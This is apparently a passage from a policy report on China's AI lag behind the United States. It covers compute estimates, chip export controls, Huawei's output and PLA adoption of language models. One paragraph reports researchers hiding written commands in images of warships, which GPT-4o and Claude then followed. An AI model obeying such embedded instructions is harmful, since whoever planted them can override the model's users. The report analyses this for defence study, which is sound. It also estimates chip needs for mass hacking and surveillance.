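| Experiments per month | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Running ten times as much reasoning rarely produces ten times the results. Suppose each program has one flaw, and the leader's agents can make 100 attempts to find it while the follower's can make ten. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the follower finds 97% of the flaws and the leader finds practically all of them. If the chance is 1%, the leader finds 63% and the follower only 10%. Extra copies therefore help most with problems that the model can solve only occasionally.

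The follower can also concentrate its chips on fewer programs. If it cares about only 10,000 of the programs, it can spend 1,200 hours on each, as the leader does. A government could go further and make its companies pool their chips. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, assumes that China will pool almost all its compute by 2027 and the United States will pool hardly any, but it still forecasts an American lead in compute.

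### Heim's argument

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the ChinaTalk version of his 2025 RAND article, Lennart Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or try out many new designs. Export controls might likewise limit how widely China could use a flagship model, even if they don't stop China from training one. Heim describes each running copy of a model as a "virtual employee" and argues that with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could employ about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to AI research.

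Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. By most measures they didn't, and they were still months behind in late 2026. This hardly weakens his case, since it leaves the United States ahead in both models and chips.

His claim that a competitive model needs only a small part of a leading country's chips has held up better, since Moonshot probably trained Kimi K2 Thinking with far less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-5. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest machines had doubled every nine months. Heim thought export controls would have more effect if such growth continued, because China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. DeepSeek's chief executive says the company already can't get enough Huawei chips to train a frontier model, so the shortage affects the quality of its model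 as well as the number of copies it can run.

Converting chips into virtual employees is also inexact. Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the calculating power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. But how fast a model runs often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little calculating power but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 for serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s under the usual method. Counting each as a full H100 would add almost 1.3 million units to China's total, though many American chips would need re-rating too.

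Finally, Heim thinks the advantage will bring benefits only "if leveraged strategically". Private companies own most American chips and use them for whatever earns money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the developers of the best models use less than half of AI compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and physical uses of AI, partly because they lacked compute. If American firms put their copies to less valuable work, having ten times as many will bring much less than ten times the benefit.

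### How large the American advantage is

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 6:1 to 16:1, largely because they count different things. The highest figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives no source for it. The closest match is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which reports that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That is about 14:1, and adding smaller American owners such as xAI could bring it to 16:1. The 80,000 Hours figure may come from this data, but that is a guess.

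Ownership figures leave out chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. Adding the smuggled chips would cut the ratio from 14:1 to about 9:1. The estimate is very uncertain, since nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI assumes in its central estimate that such cases capture a quarter of the traffic, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

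ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese developers can use:

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

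The world total was about 20 million. If Americans could use all the computing power outside China, their advantage would be about 6 to 1, with a range between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. A colleague at ChinaTalk worked backwards from what it takes to train and serve China's models and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

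Counting compute by location gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or about 7 to 1.

The ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 probably reflects the number of copies China could run in peacetime in 2026 better than 16 to 1 does, because it counts rented chips, which run a model as well as owned ones. In a war, the United States could try to cut off the rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's median estimate falls to 1.8 million and the ratio rises to about 10 to 1.

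### How chips affect the lag

80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. It attributes the shorter actual lag to distillation. China also relies on American technology for much of the compute it has. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024, most of them Chinese, and found that over 90% of the 130 were trained on Western hardware.

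After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House said the company had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It isn't clear what "banned" means here, because the United States bars exports of such chips to China, but at the time Chinese companies could generally rent them abroad, with restrictions on who used them and for what. The claim about Thailand rests mainly on the government's word, but there is other evidence that Moonshot trains abroad. The Business Times carried a Reuters report in which a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data to them. Moonshot's reliance on such chips suggests that the problem is manageable.

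Under the American rule that took effect in November, data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s supply. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, and VOA reports that officials will decide on applications case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

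Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and begun looking for compute in Europe. Internally, it expects that if it loses all access to overseas compute, the time between its major releases will grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

Longer gaps between releases increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If every Moonshot flagship starts five months behind, as K3 did, and the company releases one every six months, its lag rises from five months to 11 before each new release and averages eight. With a year between releases, it rises from five months to 17 and averages 11. Longer gaps at Moonshot would increase China's lag by less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

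Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, a company short of chips can keep improving its models for a while without a larger training run. Zhipu and DeepSeek have also been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, so the rental rule may hurt them less than it hurts Moonshot.

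### Huawei against Nvidia

Without American chips, Chinese developers would depend mainly on Huawei. Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Calculations per second, per chip (4-bit arithmetic) | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
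| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 terabytes per second (Ascend 950DT) | 8 terabytes per second (B300) |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The gap between their best chips is about to widen. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's new Rubin chip can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion calculations per second, depending on the task.

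The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, or a slower substitute. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Many of Huawei's earlier processors were also foreign. It used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million pieces of processor silicon from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Heim estimates that these gave China as much compute as a million H100s.

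Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But larger clusters spend more time passing data between chips, and Huawei's software is less mature. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan claimed to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs.

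The largest Huawei site that Epoch AI has described in detail is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The gap in new chip production is much wider than the gap in existing chips, so if China could add only chips it made itself, it would fall further behind each year as its American chips aged.

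### Whether controls defeat themselves

Critics argue that chip controls push China to build its own chip industry. An August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, supported this argument by noting that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 ran on just eight Nvidia H20s. Eight chips are enough to run one installation of the model, but training it or serving millions of people takes far more. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* offers better evidence for the critics' argument. It reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute in China after official Nvidia exports paused.

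The controls have probably sped up this shift, but Beijing wants it anyway. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Chinese officials told their AI companies to hold off on buying it, in order to protect domestic chipmakers. The chips would have been useful, since 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

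Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term and make China less vulnerable to them later. The faster Huawei grows, the less vulnerable China will be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

Efficiency is a stronger objection. If the computing power needed to run a given model halves every six months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips will be able to run as many copies in 20 months as the leader runs today. That may be all the follower needs to pose a threshold risk. Followers also need to do less research because they can copy what works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping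 up with the GPTs*. Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to close the gap, and the leader can use most efficiency gains too.

### Few copies or many

A spy agency that wants to break into one ministry needs very few copies of a good model. So does a group that wants advice on making a pathogen, because more copies wouldn't make its cultures grow faster. The American advantage in chips offers almost no protection against such uses. The new rental rule doesn't offer much either, because a customer just below the 750-chip threshold could run about 90 installations of a model the size of GLM-4.5, at eight chips each.

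Large cyber operations need more chips, but perhaps only a few thousand. Suppose an agent takes 100 hours to attack a weakly defended company and succeeds one time in ten. Breaking into 10,000 companies would then take 10 million agent-hours. At five agents per chip, about 2,800 chips could do this in a month. Getting that many might be a serious obstacle for North Korea, but ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about a thousand times as many. China would probably run short of skilled operators and useful targets before chips. Extra compute helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to check everyone's software while attackers can choose their targets.

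The number of chips a state needs for mass surveillance depends on how closely it wants to read what people write. Suppose a billion people each write 5,000 tokens a day and one chip can process 5,000 tokens a second. About 12,000 chips could process all of it once, which is enough for crude censorship. If an AI model needed 100 times as much computation to work out what each person was planning, the state would need 1.2 million chips. China could get that many only by taking a large share of its companies' chips.

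The economic risks grow most directly with compute, because every additional virtual employee needs more of it. A shortage of chips limits how many foreign customers Chinese companies can serve from their own data centres. Open weights partly avoid this limit, because a company such as Airbnb can run a Chinese model on chips it pays for itself. China can therefore gain influence from its models abroad without supplying the compute, though it earns much less that way.

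AI research also benefits from scale, so a shortage of compute can lengthen the lag itself. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference that computing scale was China's biggest disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%. A follower with a tenth of the chips can stay fairly close as long as it can learn from the leader's releases which experiments are worth repeating. To overtake the leader, it would have to find new methods while running a tenth as many experiments.

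## Turning an older model into military and intelligence capability

Having a capable model and enough chips to run it does not give an army a working AI system. Its analysts need the model on their own network, with their own data, and they have to learn when to distrust it. The full delay before a follower can use a new ability is therefore

total delay = model lag + adoption time

The adoption time runs from the day a country has a good enough model to the day its forces use it routinely. The leader has no model lag, but it has an adoption time too.

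### From a general model to a working system

A military first chooses between a closed model, which its developer can restrict or withdraw, and a weaker open-weight model that it can keep and alter. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the uses of AI models in published research into eight kinds, five of which are possible only with the weights. These include compressing a model, teaching it more general knowledge and testing it on particular hardware, all of which a military may need to do.

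The military then adds data that the developer never had, such as intelligence reports, sonar recordings and maintenance logs. Engineers can train the model further on this data or put the data in an archive that the model can search. The archive is quicker to set up and easier to keep current. Either way, somebody has to collect the records, convert them to a common format and remove errors.

Engineers must next fit the model to the available hardware. A secure headquarters may have a room full of servers cut off from the internet. Engineers can shrink Zhipu's GLM-5 from 1.5 terabytes to about 370 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, a technique called quantisation, and CNAS says this reduces accuracy only slightly. The model is still far too large for a small drone, which needs a separate small model. Engineers can train one for a single narrow job on the large model's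 answers. A model with 7 billion weights takes up only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, by Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes how engineers at a state-owned Chinese electronics group trained small models this way for street cameras. The models run on processors inside the cameras and pick out faces in poor light.

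Military testing has to account for an enemy who is trying to fool the system. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed the hidden commands, according to Cheung. A model could pass every ordinary test of image recognition and still be vulnerable to this attack.

Finally, the military has to change how its people work. Commanders have to decide who may act on the model's advice and who is responsible for mistakes, and users have to learn what kinds of errors to expect. A new model helps a headquarters little if every recommendation still has to go through the same series of offices.

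### When the follower fields first

The model lag makes up much of the total delay for some uses and very little for others. The lags below come from published estimates, but the adoption times are invented for illustration.

| Use | Model lag (months) | Adoption time (months) | Total delay (months) | Share due to the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking unit adds a model to its existing tools | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
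| An intelligence office installs a system for sorting documents | 7 | 6 | 13 | 54% |
| A headquarters reorganises its planning around AI | 7 | 36 | 43 | 16% |
| An air force designs a new aircraft around AI | 7 | 96 | 103 | 7% |

For many tasks, the follower already has a good enough model. If sorting documents needs only the ability that the best models had two years ago, a follower seven months behind has had that ability for 17 months, and any remaining delay comes from adoption.

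The Cipher Brief takes this reasoning further and calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. A follower that adopts faster can field a system before the leader does. In the example below, both countries build their first planning system, then replace its model with a better one some years later. All figures are in months, and all except the seven-month lag are again invented.

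| Step | Leader, first system | Follower, first system | Leader, upgrade | Follower, upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lag | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Choosing a model and signing a contract | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding military data | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitting it to the hardware | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Changing procedures and training users | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total delay | 30 | 26 | 7 | 13 |

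The follower fields its first system four months before the leader, because it saves 11 months on adoption and loses only seven to the lag. The leader fields the upgrade six months before the follower, because both countries now have the data, servers and trained staff, and neither has much adoption time left to save. The lag therefore matters more once armies can replace a model quickly than while they are building their first systems.

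A follower can also shorten the wait by building the whole system early around an older model, learning from the mistakes, and replacing the model when a better one comes out. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* reports that researchers see the Chinese military doing something like this by experimenting with whatever is available and hoping that small gains add up.

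Fielding first is not always an advantage. The follower in the example spends three fewer months on testing, and the errors that longer testing would have found may harm its soldiers or civilians near its targets.

### The public record on Chinese military use

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper and Reuters reported on that November. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Chinese military's main research academy. The team took an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model, with 13 billion weights, and trained it further to answer questions on military subjects. They said it did better than some other models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this.

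Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. The company also doubted that the researchers had achieved much, since they had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records. The paper shows that military researchers could adapt a foreign model that was about a year old, but not that any unit used the result.

More recent papers cover a wider range of work. Members of one unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, used the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models that could summarise computer code almost as well. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. He points out that Chinese journals usually publish one to two years after the work, so such papers show the minimum that the PLA can do now. But a paper can also describe an experiment that nobody took further.

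The PLA's requests for bids show what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with software to put faces from the library onto people in other videos. Other requests covered rapid translation of Ukrainian, detection of submarines from sonar data, and prediction of social unrest.

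Most of the budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and they found no requests for major weapons. They also say the requests don't show whether any contractor produced something that worked. The data exclude classified purchases, so they may also leave out the PLA's most advanced projects.

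Contract awards are slightly better evidence, because they show that the PLA has committed money. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 award notices from the same two years. Traditional defence companies led the market, but newer suppliers and research institutions also played a significant part. CNAS reports from the same data that 70% of the organisations that won contracts were non-traditional suppliers with no declared state ownership. Both findings can be true if many small companies won one or two contracts each and the established companies won many.

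After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its models began to appear in PLA purchases. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents over six months with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, which builds its servers mainly around Huawei chips. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so the DeepSeek notices are a tiny part of the total. Reuters found its own evidence that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

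Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some claim that it needs about 40% less energy to train than GPT-4-class models, or that it is an eighth of GPT-4's size and so could run on drones. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or training energy, so nobody outside the company can check these comparisons. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy were more cautious. They considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred DeepSeek-V3, which they called more compact, but they found that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The size comparison is puzzling, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model and the two have the same number of weights. V3 does answer faster, because it doesn't write out long reasoning first.

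Most public evidence of day-to-day use concerns support work. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), published by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), relays a newspaper report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek for non-combat work and was studying whether it could help in combat. The Cipher Brief notes that FDD has also linked DeepSeek to the modernisation of military health care. A senior designer of Chinese fighter aircraft said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

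The evidence for intelligence work is less direct. *Artificial Eyes*, by the security company Recorded Future, judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek to analyse publicly available information. It bases this on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and contractors have a reason to advertise the PLA as a customer.

Chinese police forces have tried using DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, combine case files and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau describe most of this as pilot projects. Local police mainly use the model to draft documents, and their daily work still depends on large numbers of people. A police academy's journal article promising predictive policing is therefore poor evidence of what local police do.

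American lawmakers are especially worried about Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China devote an annex of their joint report to the company and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations. The Commerce Department restricted American exports to Zhipu in January 2025, saying the company helped to modernise China's military. A cyber force with a close relationship to a developer might get a model before its publication, along with advice on how to adapt it. But because Zhipu publishes its weights, the force could use GLM-5.3 without one. The committees' chairmen argue that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cyber. In this field, the time a military unit needs to adopt a model adds little further delay.

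These sources are good evidence that the PLA is trying out language models widely, but weak evidence that it depends on them for anything in combat. Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent".

### Money, organisation and skills

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how well a military uses an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the military must reorganise to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But over the next two decades the American and Japanese navies did more to make carriers their main striking force, while many British admirals still saw them as support for battleships.

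On Horowitz's theory, language models should spread quickly for simple tasks, because they are cheap to obtain, commercial companies have already paid to develop them, and an officer can use one to draft a report without changing anyone else's job. Handing over part of a commander's judgement is much harder. The Chinese record fits this so far, with plenty of drafting and small experiments but little sign of reorganisation. The PLA's many small, quick contracts are a good sign for its ability to adopt AI, since Horowitz counts willingness to experiment as part of that ability. However, Probasco and colleagues found that many of the PLA's requests for bids required companies to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest AI companies.

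The PLA also has an unusual reason to want AI decision-support systems. It regards its officers as weak at making decisions and sees the systems as a way to compensate. This could lead it to buy the systems sooner without learning to use them well any sooner, because officers who make poor decisions may also be poor at noticing when the software is wrong.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it, and that spreading it takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. His claim is about whole economies over decades. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools more widely and became the stronger economy. Ding and Allan Dafoe also argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity changed warfare slowly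 and in many small ways, and that the countries that benefited most had a broad industrial base.

If Ding is right, a seven-month lag hardly matters to the balance of power over 30 years. DeepSeek's rapid spread in China might then alarm Americans. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that ports and the governments of major cities adopted generative AI within two months of R1's launch, although many areas lacked the computing power and energy to do much with it. Stanford University's 2026 index ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore.

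But announcing a chatbot is much easier than changing how a port works, and Ding himself has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. His theory is also little help in assessing the next cyber attack, which may need only one skilled team.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a rival can't reproduce them even with stolen plans. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years. A century later, China reportedly stole much information about American stealth fighters but still struggled to build a comparable engine, because much of the necessary knowledge existed only in the experience of the engineers and firms that had built earlier engines.

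Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to the system around a model but not to the model's weights, because a copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original. To control 80 aircraft with AI, the PLA would need radio links that survive jamming, sensors that give consistent positions, and crews who have practised together. Stealing the model used in an American targeting system would provide none of these. The theory therefore predicts that a follower could catch up quickly in tasks that consist almost entirely of software, such as hacking or translation, and slowly in air or naval combat. That fits the published evidence, but the PLA has not fought a major war for decades, so its ability to combine all these parts is untested.

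### The leader's own obstacles

The American military has had trouble adopting AI too. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not change to match. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into something people trust in operations. He said common problems include a lack of clean data, unclear authority and difficulty connecting to old systems.

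The best models can be harder to turn into military capability. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or equipment for troops who may lose their connection. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI for use where connections may fail, but it was still at an early stage. The PLA can install an open-weight model on any machine. The Pentagon can too, but it would then give up much of the American lead.

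The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed another risk of depending on closed models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million contract. Talks later broke down because the company would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

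A military has good reason to want control over tools it depends on in war, and a developer may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable to choose targets. The dispute could delay American military use of AI no matter who was right. If replacing Claude took seven months, as the leader's upgrade did in the example above, the Pentagon's delay would equal China's average lag between 2023 and 2025.

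But American adoption has sometimes been fast. CNAS cites reports that Claude helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was less than a year after the contract. The American military already had years of experience developing AI for intelligence and targeting, having launched Project Maven in 2017. No public evidence shows the PLA using AI on a scale close to this.

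Chinese companies can't easily refuse the Party, but their engineers still have to clean the data, test the system and persuade officers to use it. The best-documented use of a frontier model in war is American, even though American companies can refuse. The Cipher Brief therefore oversimplifies when it says that China can put its technology companies to work for the army tomorrow while the United States must first pass a law.

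### Where an older model is good enough

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, so even a mediocre model can help them a lot. Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages a day, of which 10,000 matter. An older model finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, while a frontier model finds 95% and wrongly flags 2%.

| Method | Messages analysts read | Important messages found |
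|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 58,500 | 585 |
| Older model | 58,500 | 9,000 |
| Frontier model | 29,300 | 9,500 |

The older model multiplies the number of important messages found by about 15. The frontier model adds only another 6%, although it also halves the amount analysts have to read. An agency with plenty of analysts might therefore lose little by using last year's model.

Planning support is similar if a person checks the result. CNAS thinks Chinese models were already good enough in early 2026 for selective use in analysis and planning. On a test of work in a computer terminal, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 56% and 51%, compared with 54% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Claude Opus 4.6. A staff officer may find any of them useful for a first draft of a supply schedule. The test covers software work, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the models would plan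 ammunition and fuel supplies.

Small drones often can't run a frontier language model, even if their owner has one. They need a compact model that can recognise a vehicle and steer towards it within a fraction of a second, possibly without a radio link. Battery life, cameras and the number of drones may matter more than a few months of progress in general AI. Older models also work well for influence campaigns, because writing a fake post in fluent Taiwanese Mandarin doesn't require expert reasoning. The PLA's request for a library of fakes is mainly about producing them quickly and in large numbers.

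Having a frontier model matters more when errors have serious consequences or an opponent adapts. If a model proposes 1,000 targets a day and misidentifies 5% of them, 50 strikes a day could hit the wrong place, compared with 20 at an error rate of 2%. The best models have an advantage in cyber operations because a long attack fails if any essential step fails. In electronic warfare, each side changes its signals to defeat the other's last method, so the side with the better model may find the next method first.

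Even sorting intelligence can become a contest between rival models. Recorded Future thinks the PLA is probably worried that foreign agencies will use generative AI to plant convincing false material for its analysts to find. An older model might sort genuine messages well but fail to detect those forged by a newer one.

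## Other paths to advanced AI

Almost every published estimate of China's lag compares language models or agents built on them. That is the right comparison if the most advanced AI keeps coming from language models. But if a different kind of system could also produce the most advanced AI, a follower could trail by seven months on every language-model benchmark and still develop it first. A follower might also gain power from specialised machines, or from using ordinary models more widely than the leader does.

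### Chinese critics of language models

Language models learn from text, images and other records that people have made. Many senior Chinese scientists doubt that this alone can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for CSET, collects their objections. Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, says the models use computation inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world.

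The most popular alternative is embodied AI, in which a robot, a car or a simulated character learns from the results of its own actions. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describing a closed loop in which the model predicts what will happen, acts through "hands and feet", and uses the result to correct itself. Supporters like this approach partly because the physical world never runs out of new data.

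Other researchers copy features of real nervous systems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works with spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send timed pulses as brain cells do. His colleague Xu Bo has co-written a paper on reducing "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Zhu wants AI to be "value-driven", with built-in values that lead it to choose its own tasks and judge what it learns. Hannas and colleagues think this approach also appeals to the Communist Party, which finds language models hard to censor.

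The research is less radical than the speeches. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 Chinese papers and highlighted 24 that address the weaknesses of language models. Many of the 24 try to improve language models rather than replace them. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, co-wrote one of them. Tang thinks AI will need a body to reach human level, but Zhipu still builds some of China's best language models.

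Later results have also weakened some of the criticisms. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models had no core "reasoning engine" and that attempts to improve their reasoning had not solved this. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 could solve most of the abstract puzzles and nearly all the contest mathematics in CAISI's tests. Language models still make things up, and a mathematics contest doesn't test whether a model can handle physical tasks. But the case for another path is weaker now than when language models seemed likely to stall. Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a May 2026 commentary, claimed that leading researchers were "quietly abandoning the scaling laws", the rules of thumb that bigger models do better. Zhipu, however, went on to develop a model with about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.

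Embodied AI also depends on language models. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, interprets them with a language model and produces movements. Pu Muming, who heads a major Chinese neuroscience consortium, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain. If he is right, a country that trails in language models may also trail in the models that control robots.

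Chinese governments pay for much of this work. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) reports that the city of Beijing plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that provinces are funding local embodied AI companies, and suggests that leading the field could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI. But CSET's researchers warn that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot experience and one without, and compare them on tasks that involve no robot. If the first did much better, physical experience would be adding to general intelligence.

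### The Wuhan programme

China is testing these ideas in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same high-tech zone. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's authorities announced a platform to bring AI into local industry. In November 2022, Peking University led the creation of an institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, included similar simulations in its 2025 funding guide.

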